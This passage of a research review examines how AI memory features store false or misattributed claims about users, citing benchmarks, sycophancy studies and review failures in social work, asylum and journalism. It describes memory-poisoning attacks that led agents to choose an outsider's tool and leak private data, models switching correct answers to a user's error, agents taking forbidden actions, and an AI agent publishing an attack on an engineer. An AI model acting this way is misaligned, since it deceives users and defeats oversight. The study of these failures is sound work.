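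| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

The padding in HaluMem-Long hurt some systems much more than others:

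| System | Recall | Accuracy | Updates correct | Updates omitted | Answers correct | Answers false | Answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 3.2% | 46.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 54.6% |
| Mem0-Graph | 2.2% | 41.3% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 32.4% | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| Memobase | 6.2% | 25.6% | 4.1% | 95.4% | 33.6% | 29.5% | 37.0% |
| MemOS | 81.9% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 34.5% | 64.4% | 16.6% | 19.0% |
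| Supermemory | 53.0% | 29.7% | 17.0% | 82.4% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| Zep | – | – | 37.4% | 62.1% | 50.2% | 22.5% | 27.3% |

Zep has no extraction scores because its software cannot list all the entries from one session. Several people who wrote HaluMem also helped develop MemOS, which did best on most measures, so an independent test of that ranking would be useful.

No system's accuracy exceeded 62%, so at least 38% of each system's entries contained something the source didn't support. In one example, a user writes that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system records that the user dislikes parrots.

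The errors were concentrated in entries that matched none of those the benchmark expected. In HaluMem-Medium, entries that matched an expected one scored 86–92% for accuracy. For the rest, the accuracy calculated from the published counts was only about 4–15%. A system that stores everything it can find may therefore remember more of what matters but also record many more false details.

Chen and colleagues also had the simulated assistant mention false details that the user didn't confirm. MemOS ignored only 45% of these in the shorter dataset and 29% in the longer one. Mem0 ignored 88% in the longer dataset, but its recall there was 3%, so it was storing hardly anything.

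Most update failures were omissions. Five of the six systems missed more than half of the expected updates in both datasets, while at most 1.2% of updates introduced wrong information. A missed update can be just as misleading to the user as a false one, because it can leave an entry that is no longer true. For example, the store may still describe someone's health as good after it has worsened.

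HaluMem doesn't score retrieval separately, on the grounds that retrieval selects existing text and rarely generates any. But a poor selection can still mislead, as when a search returns a user's first message and not her correction. Poor retrieval can also distort the other scores. To check an update, the evaluators looked at the ten entries the system ranked as most relevant, so they would have counted a correct entry in eleventh place as missing.

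### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

HaluMem's users are fictional, but in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the accounts of 80 real ChatGPT users. These users had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The records linked each entry to the message that triggered it.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries unprompted. Only 84 followed a message containing an explicit request. The researchers identified these requests by searching for expressions such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", so they may have missed requests in other words or languages, and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger analysis by Garimella, used a language model to label 12,112 entries from 766 users and found signs of a request in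 only 0.6%.

About half of the entries (52%) described something psychological, most often a wish, preference or goal. These entries are easy to get wrong because they depend on the user's attitude as well as the facts.

To find out how closely the entries followed what users had written, Dash and colleagues first measured how many of an entry's words also appeared in the user's text. They repeated this with progressively more text:

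| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found there |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier messages in the conversation | 63% |
| Those messages and earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| All of the above and memories from past conversations | 84% |

The paper summarizes the last result as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote. But the figure is an average word overlap, not the share of memories found to be correct. The comparison text also includes earlier memories, so a memory that copied a false one would score 100%.

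Even a close match with the user's own message doesn't prove that the user asserted the content. Dana wrote, "My manager has moved my deadline twice. Could it be because I complained about overtime?" By the same measure, a false entry can easily beat a true one:

| Possible entry | Words also in Dana's message | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| "User's manager moved deadline because user complained about overtime" | 7 of 9 (78%) | No |
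| "User asked whether complaining about overtime had led to the deadline changes" | 3 of 12 (25%) | Yes |

The false entry scores higher because it reuses her words and omits only that she was asking. Comparing meanings instead of words helps with paraphrases, but the two entries are about the same events, so they could still score similarly.

The researchers' third method is more relevant here. They asked GPT-4o whether each memory entry followed from the user's conversations and earlier memories. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

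In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. The person probably likes Nirvana, but might have been choosing music for a friend. Some of the lowest ratings may be too low, because the information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Still, 23% of the entries either went beyond stating or paraphrasing what the user had written or lacked visible support, and the model would receive them in later conversations in much the same way as the rest.

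### Invented details in personalized writing

A model can also add details about a user when it writes something for them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked for six kinds of personalized writing. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four categories:

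| Category | Definition | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | The user enjoys climbing, after calling a climbing trip "amazing" | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | The user might be a night owl, after watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design | 10.5% |
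| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts given | The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues treat the last two categories as errors. Together they made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%. About three-quarters of the models' claims about users went beyond what the users had said if the "reasonable" claims, which are still inferences, are also counted.

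The error rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Stereotyped or fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

Some of these tasks invite guessing. Someone who asks, "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", knows the assistant has never seen it, so inventing "a few plants" does little harm. The grading also counted claims that the request implied, such as the claim that a person asking for a weekend itinerary was planning a trip. The recommendation letters are more worrying, because an employer may believe that an applicant "mentored junior colleagues" even though nobody told the model that.

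When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer from the facts, the grader found only 0.7–4.6% of the claims incorrect. The models apparently made far fewer errors when drawing conclusions than when writing a convincing letter. They were less reliable when asked to audit their own writing. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as stereotyped or fabricated, while the grader classified 49% that way.

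The grader agreed with a human annotator on whether a claim was acceptable in 95% of 400 sampled cases. Its ratings measure whether claims are supported, not whether they are true. The models made fewer unsupported claims about people who defied stereotypes (37.0%) than about people who fitted them (44.8%), but these figures don't show which group had more false claims made about it.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build profiles

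Dash and colleagues studied entries stored as separate notes, which is how ChatGPT's memory worked when it launched in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote these notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Few of the entries in the donated data followed an explicit request, so ChatGPT must often have acted on cues less explicit than an instruction.

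In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on many past chats. A new version replaced the earlier system in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says some users can switch back to a list. It also says memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

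A profile can stay current, unlike a list of old notes. OpenAI gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But if the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the update would replace a correct record of her plans with a false statement that she went.

A profile may also make errors harder to trace. Dash and colleagues could match each note to a single message, whereas a profile sentence based on a dozen chats may not come from any one message. ChatGPT can show sources for a personalized reply, but OpenAI warns that they may not include everything that shaped it. The summary that users see may also be incomplete, so memory could contain a false statement that the summary doesn't show.

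OpenAI's published tests measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current. The Decoder reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 82.8% for the 2026 one. A system scores well by using relevant information correctly, so it could invent a hobby and still pass if no test question involved hobbies. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of statements in a typical profile that the user never made.

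Claude's memory has changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version, now used by only a small number of organizations, that combines a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. Claude now saves separate topics while the user is chatting. By default it doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, which limits the damage a false entry could do. It can still store information about someone's job and colleagues, and Anthropic gives the example of a deadline that has moved.

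Gemini relies more on searching existing material. According to Venkatachary's *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026), it searches a user's emails, photos and other data when a question requires them, then selects and combines what seems relevant. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists custom instructions, past chats and connected apps as its sources. Users can also ask Gemini to remember something specific, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending the automatic use of past chats to free users outside Europe.

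In November, Google began adding a Memory summary that users can view and edit, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*. Its categories include relationships, professional background and travel, as Emirates 24|7's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) reports. The three products now compare as follows:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
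|---|---|---|---|
| Main form of memory | A written profile | Separate topics | Saved information and a summary, plus material found for each question |
| How it gets there | A background process combines many chats | Claude saves topics during chats | Users save information; Gemini also searches past chats and apps |
| Sources besides chats | Files and connected apps such as Gmail | Tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating work | Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube |

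A memory feature that draws on emails and receipts can make errors that one limited to chats would not. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may assume that a user kept an item they bought, or that concert tickets bought for a brother reflect the user's own taste. It may also mistake a mother for a grandmother or miss a divorce. Gemini can thus attribute a preference or a relationship to a user who has never discussed it with any assistant.

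### How one entry affects many replies

A false memory entry can affect any later conversation in which the system retrieves it as relevant, whereas an error in an ordinary reply usually affects only the conversation in which it appears.

Suppose an assistant has stored "Dana's manager is retaliating against her." When Dana asks for help with her annual self-review, the assistant might suggest that she defend herself against criticism nobody has made. If she asks whether to accept a new project, it might warn her that her manager could be setting her up to fail. If she asks for a short email about holiday dates, it might write an oddly formal one. None of these replies has to mention retaliation, so Dana could easily take them for general advice and never look for the stored entry that influenced them.

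The error is easier to notice when the false fact appears in the reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user at home in California asks for somewhere that still sells takeaway food, and the older system recommends restaurants in Singapore because its memory was not updated after the user's trip ended. The user would spot that mistake at once. But ChatGPT can also use remembered details when it writes a web search, so a false entry may affect which pages it finds as well as how it describes them.

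Even a true memory entry can influence responses too much. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. If the person had only asked for a café once, on a friend's behalf, the same itinerary would be based on a preference they never had.

False entries may also reinforce themselves. A model that reads one can repeat it in a reply, and the system can then extract it again from the new conversation. The store would then contain two entries that seem to confirm each other but came from the same mistake. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, because the overlap in wording rose so much when they included memories from past conversations. People often return to the same subjects, which could also explain the increase.

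Sun and colleagues tested how inferences build up by having models maintain profiles of just two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, but the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

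Many false entries probably do little harm. ChatGPT uses memory only when doing so seems likely to improve a reply, so a false entry such as "User likes Nirvana" may never affect replies to someone who doesn't ask about music. None of these studies measured how many replies a typical false entry changes in everyday use.

A false entry can also remain after the user deletes the chat that would show it was wrong. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a ChatGPT memory created from it, and Claude likewise keeps entries from deleted conversations. If Dana deleted the chat about her deadline because she didn't want a record of it, she could lose the record of what she actually asked while the claim about retaliation stayed in memory.

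## How memory loses track of who said what

A memory entry can attribute to the user something that someone else said in the conversation. Suppose the assistant suggests that Dana's manager is retaliating against her, and the memory feature writes "Dana believes her manager is retaliating against her". HaluMem counted unsupported entries of every kind, whereas several newer experiments look specifically at whether memory records the right speaker.

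### How a suggestion becomes a belief

The model that writes the notes can usually see who said what, because each turn carries a role label. In Dana's case it reads her question about the deadline, the assistant's "It might be retaliation" and her answer, "I'm not sure." The error can then arise as follows:

1. The model looks for information that would be useful later. Retaliation would explain the deadline changes, so it seems worth keeping, and "I'm not sure" doesn't.
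2. It rewrites the suggestion as a sentence that makes sense without the conversation, and "might" disappears.
3. The sentence needs a subject. The notes are about the user, so the model writes "Dana believes".
4. The system stores the sentence without the role labels, so nothing connects it with the assistant.

Instructions for writing memory notes can encourage a system to lose track of who said what. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested one set of instructions that asks for notes from every turn except the system's. Each note must be a single short statement with no information about its source. Leaving out the source saves space and does no harm as long as every claim came from the user.

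Other material can go the same way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists documents, tool results and messages from other agents among the possible origins of a memory entry. In Dana's case they could produce notes like these:

| Source | What the conversation contains | Possible false note |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | "It might be retaliation." | Dana believes her manager is retaliating |
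| A document | An article Dana uploads calls deadline changes a common form of retaliation | Dana thinks deadline changes are a form of retaliation |
| A tool | A calendar search finds that HR is free on Friday | Dana plans to meet HR on Friday |
| Another person | Dana: "My colleague says it's retaliation." | Dana says it's retaliation |

In the last row, the person who made the statement is not the person whose view it describes. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) warns that ordinary notes can merge the two, and its own system stores them in separate fields. For the colleague's remark, it would record Dana as the speaker and the colleague as the holder of the view.

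A simpler mix-up can happen when speakers share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested a single store of facts from ten long conversations, where some speakers had the same name as someone in another conversation. For questions about those speakers, 54.3% of the prompts included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by participant cut this to 30.1%. These figures measure how often prompts included the wrong person's facts, not how often the answers were wrong, since a model might ignore those facts.

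Models may also be poor at recognizing their own contributions. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which six models had to identify whether the user or the model had supplied the second word of a pair. They were almost perfect on their own words when the task demanded little memory. After a delay, they did better on the user's words, although that advantage was fragile. Word pairs are very different from opinions about a manager, but if the result carries over, a model would be more likely to forget that the suggestion was its own than that the question was Dana's.

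The assistant's factual mistakes can enter memory too. According to *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a trace of a wrong answer may remain there after the error stops appearing in replies.

### Measuring what the notes leave out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied how notes about a user's opinions affect later answers. Their benchmark, MIST, measures sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. It uses 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 everyday moral dilemmas where people largely agree on the right action.

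For each question, a language model wrote a plausible mistaken view. Two models then simulated a short chat in which a user defended that view and an assistant politely corrected it. The model under test then answered the original question with no earlier conversation, with the full chat, or with only the notes that a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had made from the chat.

The main measure counts only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself:

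$$\text{Sycophancy} = \frac{\text{correct answers that changed to the user's error}}{\text{correct answers without any conversation}}$$

GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly when asked without a conversation. It changed 5.7% of those answers (about 11) to match the user's error when given the full chat, and 41.2% (about 78) when given Mem0's notes. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

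Four other models showed the same pattern on the moral questions. The table comes from a separate set of runs, so the figures for GPT-5.2 differ slightly:

| Model | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
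| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

In most of these chats the user held the mistaken view, so a note beginning "User believes" was usually a fair attribution. The notes were misleading because they left out the other side of the conversation. In one dilemma, a mother smells something while putting her baby in the car. The simulated user had conceded that prompt nappy changes matter for the baby's skin, but thought a short delay was fine. Mem0 recorded the opinion about the delay but not the concession, and the model under test switched to the wrong answer.

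### Why the notes had this effect

Bensal and colleagues blame extraction. To test this, they varied the material that the model received and the prompt that introduced it. Sycophancy on the moral questions was as follows:

| Material | Prompt presenting it as memories | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Full chat | 21.4% | 12.6% |

The notes produced more sycophancy than the chat under either prompt, which supports the explanation. But presenting the same chat as a set of memories also raised the rate, from 12.6% to 21.4%, so extraction can't account for the whole effect.

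Shortening the conversation doesn't by itself explain the sycophancy either. When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of various lengths, sycophancy on the moral questions averaged 57% of the rate with notes and didn't steadily rise or fall with summary length. They conclude that the problem comes from keeping isolated pieces of what the user said and discarding the assistant's replies.

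Changing the assistant's behaviour gave further support. Zep sometimes stores the assistant's statements as well as the user's, and sycophancy with its notes fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant firmly disagreed instead of agreeing. With Mem0, this made almost no difference (43.7% against 42.1%), but the rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

Mem0 therefore registered the user's clear retraction, which is encouraging for people who correct themselves. This wouldn't necessarily help Dana, because "I'm not sure" isn't a retraction.

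### Better answers from a less accurate record

If the notes mislead because they omit the assistant's corrections, including those corrections should help. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, using GPT-5.2 to answer the questions. The first added a warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions. The second relabeled every assistant turn as "user" before Mem0 processed the chat, so that it would extract information from both speakers. The third replaced extraction with a prose summary that kept the two speakers apart.

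The last column gives accuracy on a separate test of recall from long conversations:

| Change | Sycophancy, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 56.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning | 26.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant turns relabelled "user" | 20.3% | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Summary that keeps speakers apart | 12.8% | 83.0% | 75.7% |

Relabelling halved sycophancy and slightly improved recall, but it also made the notes false by attributing the assistant's objections to the user. In one chat, the user argued that a man called John should end a relationship by text message. Mem0's original note recorded that opinion. After relabelling, the note said that the user preferred a text but "also believes breakups should be in person for respect and empathy". In a chat about parallel computing, the new note said the user held "conflicting views".

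For this reason, Bensal and colleagues call relabelling a probe, not something to deploy. They used it to test whether the missing corrections were causing the sycophancy. The result suggests that they were, and that corrections help even when the notes credit them to the wrong person. But the researchers warn that personalization is risky when a memory can't separate a user's belief from an assistant's correction.

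This is the study's most important result for misattribution, because all three measures in the table improved while the record of the user's views got worse. A developer who looked only at those scores would have good reason to adopt the change. The same relabelling of Dana's chat would present both "It might be retaliation" and "I'm not sure" as her words. The note might then read, "Dana thinks it might be retaliation but isn't sure," which sounds careful but still attributes the assistant's idea to her.

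The summaries avoided this problem and did better on every measure. A typical one reported that the user argued for going to a seminar while ill, and that the assistant stressed health and the risk of spreading the illness. Sycophancy was still about twice as high as with the full chat. GPT-5.2 wrote the summaries, so some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than from the format.

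Bensal and colleagues think it is more promising to have the extraction step record both positions under the right names, though they didn't test this. They don't recommend replacing extraction with summaries. Their summary method can't reconcile a new summary with older ones, so they expect it to get worse as conversations accumulate.

### Authority collapse

Zhan and colleagues ask what a system may do with a stored claim, given where the claim came from. They use the term "authority collapse" for cases in which a note keeps a claim but loses the limits that its source placed on its use. In their notation, this leads to an error when

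$$\hat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell)$$

Here $\hat{\Pi}(m)$ is the set of uses that the note *m* appears to allow, and $\Pi(\ell)$ is the set that the original source allows. An assistant's guess about retaliation might reasonably prompt a follow-up question to Dana. A note that records the guess as Dana's belief appears to allow much more, such as telling HR this on her behalf. This can happen even when the claim is true.

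Their benchmark assigns a source by these rules:

- If the user states the whole claim or explicitly endorses it, the source is the user, and the claim can support facts, preferences and decisions about them.
- If the claim began with the assistant and the user did not explicitly endorse it, the source is the assistant, and the claim can't establish what the user wants.
- If it came from a tool result, a document or a third party's report inside one, the source is the tool, and the system needs the user's approval before acting on it.

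The source of a claim is whoever established the whole claim, not whoever repeated it last. Under these rules, the deadline changes are Dana's claim and the retaliation is the assistant's, since saying "I'm not sure" doesn't endorse a claim.

The researchers started from 50 customer-service conversations and inserted claims in matched pairs. In one version the user makes the claim, and in the other it comes only from another source. For example, the claim that the user's home city is Asterhaven comes either from the user or only from a third-party report. A correct system can store "The user's home city is Asterhaven" without qualification only if the user said it.

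Seven models wrote notes under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products. Another model judged the notes. When the user had not made the claim, the results were:

| What the note could turn into what | Lost its source, share of all cases | Lost its source, share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Third party's report into a fact about the user | 39.1% | 71.5% |
| Outside procedure into a standing rule | 34.2% | 85.5% |
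| Unconfirmed claim into an established fact | 16.6% | 77.6% |
| Mixed user and tool evidence into an unqualified claim | 16.0% | 83.1% |
| Assistant's suggestion into the user's decision | 13.0% | 47.4% |
| Outside suggestion into the user's preference | 3.3% | 20.7% |
| Tool's observation into the user's intention | 2.4% | 70.2% |

Dana's case is closest to the fifth row. The models usually left out the assistant's suggestion, but when they kept it, they presented it as the user's own decision nearly half the time.

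Across all seven types, the notes lost the source in 17.8% of cases, preserved it in 8.2% and omitted the claim in 74.0%. This loss of source occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one set of Mem0 instructions, stored none of the claims. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error rate (5.2%, against 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), mostly because it kept so few of these claims. It lost the source for 47% of those it kept.

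### What agents do with the notes

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a note and a task that depended on it. With the source removed, the agents couldn't tell when they should take the action and when they shouldn't. They took it in 50.3% of the cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of the cases where they should.

Naming the source in the note helped, but agents still took the forbidden action 40.5% of the time. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that controlled access to a system. How confident the wording sounded affected the agent's decisions more than who had made the claim. The agent granted access just as readily when the note attributed a confident claim to a user as when it gave no source, but almost never when the note said that a user "thinks" the claim is true.

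Explicit labels worked much better. When the labels were correct and the text also named the source, the rate of forbidden actions was 2.7%, and the agents completed slightly more of the permitted actions. In a test of the whole process, one model wrote the notes and another identified the message each note came from. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and permitted actions stayed almost the same (139 and 140). The researchers had used some of these cases to choose the models, but in the 70 cases not used in development, forbidden actions also fell, from 10 to none.

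These results have several limits:

- The inserted claims had exact values, such as a city, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a system would store a vague suspicion as the user's.
- The researchers ran each combination once and adapted the products' instructions to a common format, so the figures don't describe the products themselves.
- The labels depend on which message a claim came from. If Dana pasted her colleague's email into the chat, the only source would be a message from Dana, and the rules could treat the colleague's accusation as hers.

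### Simple cases that newer systems get right

Models can often keep track of the source if told to, but evidently don't do so by default. Zhan and colleagues marked the inserted claim and required the models to store it, which raised the error rate to 55.8%. When they also told the models to distinguish what the user said from what an assistant suggested or a tool reported, the rate fell to 9.9% on average. It fell to 2.3% for GPT-5.5 and to 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done worst without the instruction. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, still made the error in 29.7% of cases.

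In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a memory system would keep track of who a purchase was for. A simulated user mentioned buying something, such as jasmine tea, as a birthday gift for a sister. All ten of the system's notes recorded that it was a gift for her, as did all ten from a version that wrote plain notes without separate fields for evidence and scope.

The models that used the notes did worse. When asked what the user should buy for themselves, one model gave the expected answer in none of ten cases and the other in one. But the user had also said they liked jasmine tea, so recommending it wasn't clearly a mistake. Lu and colleagues say the test doesn't measure attribution alone. The models failed more clearly when users asked the assistant to forget a preference. The notes recorded the request every time, but one model followed it in only one of ten cases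 and the other in two.

Extraction errors can also be rare in longer conversations. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces wrong answers back to the operation that caused them, found very few in a system called EverMemOS, including in conversations among several people, though retrieval still failed often.

Good instructions can still leave a gap. The note-writing rules in *DyadMem* (2026) forbid turning "the user suspects" into an objective fact, which would rule out "Dana's manager is retaliating against her". But that rule would allow "Dana suspects retaliation", even though the suspicion was the assistant's. Rules for writing notes need to cover who said something as well as how certain it was.

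### Outsiders' preferences

The same weakness lets outsiders get their own preferences stored as the user's. Zhan and colleagues call deliberate use of this weakness "authority laundering".

In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this on five memory systems and six models. In one test, agents later chose a tool the outsider controlled in 92.37% of cases on average. In another, they also gave that tool private information in 69.57% of cases. The researchers designed these attacks and ran them in a simulation, so the rates measure how vulnerable the systems were rather than how often users encounter the problem.

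Companies are already trying something similar. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were trying to get AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources or recommend them first. It found more than 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants stored the claims.

A false preference planted in an assistant's memory can do more damage than an advertisement, because the assistant has good reason to follow its user's preferences without asking each time. The user can recognize an advertisement as someone else's opinion, but a recommendation based on a planted preference looks like personal advice. A user who finds the entry in memory may assume they once said it.

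## Why human review misses false attributions

Organizations that use AI to draft records usually make a person responsible for checking them. The social worker approves the case note, the police officer signs the report, and the journalist confirms a quotation before printing it. To spot a false attribution, the reviewer needs either the original words or an accurate memory of them, and reading the AI's text can change that memory.

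### Social work records

Many British social workers use tools that record their meetings with clients and draft notes from the recording. According to CARE (2026), a Christian charity, the Ada Lovelace Institute found such tools in 85 local authorities. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published its research on them in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who bought or evaluated the tools, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). (The account by CASCAIDr (2026), an organization concerned with social care law, counts the managers among the 39.)

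The social workers said the tools saved them time. But CARE reports that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal ideation. In one case, the summary recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. Someone who reads that record later has little reason to doubt it, because a social worker was in the room and approved the note.

The study relied on interviews with social workers, so it gives no error rate. It also can't show how well review works, because false statements that nobody noticed would not come up in the interviews.

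*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the researchers also found staff views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. If a manager assumes that the social worker compared the note with the recording, and the social worker assumes that the council tested the tool, a false statement may reach the file without anyone having looked for it.

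In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) makes the institute's case that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with clients, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. Careful review, however, takes up some of the time the tools save.

### Asylum interviews and police reports

The UK Home Office has measured errors in a similar tool, Asylum Case Summarisation. The tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which take decision-makers a long time to analyse, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Before the pilot, technical specialists read every summary and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the decision-makers who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them, according to a Home Office answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page.

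The 9% includes summaries that only left something out, so the share that attributed a false statement to an applicant could be much lower. The figure measures the tool's errors but doesn't measure whether decision-makers would have caught them, because the specialists removed the bad summaries before anyone could rely on them. The Home Office could have tested this by putting some of the rejected summaries into a mock exercise and counting how many the decision-makers noticed.

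The tool came into full use in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*. That month a Home Office minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that a person still decides each claim and has to read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is a stronger safeguard than approval from memory, because the decision-maker has the transcript. But someone who reads the summary first may read a long transcript looking for confirmation. If the applicant said "I think they were police" and the summary says "The applicant states that police detained him", the reader may find the word "police" in the transcript and overlook "I think".

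Some police officers in the United States use software that drafts reports from their body camera audio. According to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025), the officer fills in a few blanks and submits the edited draft, which may become the only official account of the incident.

Axon, which sells one of these products, Draft One, has added features meant to make officers read the draft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) describes prompts for the officer to insert missing details, and the ACLU of Oregon describes a feature that deliberately puts nonsense into the text. Both organizations doubt that busy officers will review the output as carefully as they should.

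Inserting blanks and obvious nonsense into a draft could expose an officer who submits it without opening it, but a false attribution usually reads like a normal sentence. Suppose a driver says, "My brother's been drinking, so I drove," and the draft reads, "The driver said he had been drinking." An officer could fill in the street name, delete a nonsense sentence and still miss the false attribution. Because the blanks and nonsense mark places that need attention, they might even make the rest of the draft look finished.

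### Two invented quotations

Checking what people said is a basic part of journalism, yet two well-known publications printed invented quotations in early 2026.

On 14 April, the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats" in a March speech. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the newspaper replaced the passage on 1 May with real quotations from a speech he gave in April. The editors explained in a note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". They said the reporter should have checked it.

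A reader apparently questioned the quotation on social media the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The newspaper still took more than two weeks to correct the article.

The technology site Ars Technica made a similar mistake on 13 February in an article about the engineer Scott Shambaugh. He had rejected code submitted by an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article included quotations attributed to his blog post about the attack. Shambaugh replied that he hadn't written them and that Ars Technica had not contacted him, according to Techdirt. Two days after publication, Ars Technica retracted the article and acknowledged in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter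 Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

The reporter said he had been working from bed with a fever and had used an experimental tool to extract "verbatim source material", according to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. A language model writes an extract word by word, as it writes everything else, so an invented sentence can look the same as a copied one unless other software compares the result with the source.

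People at different stages of publication typically see different things:

| Person | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
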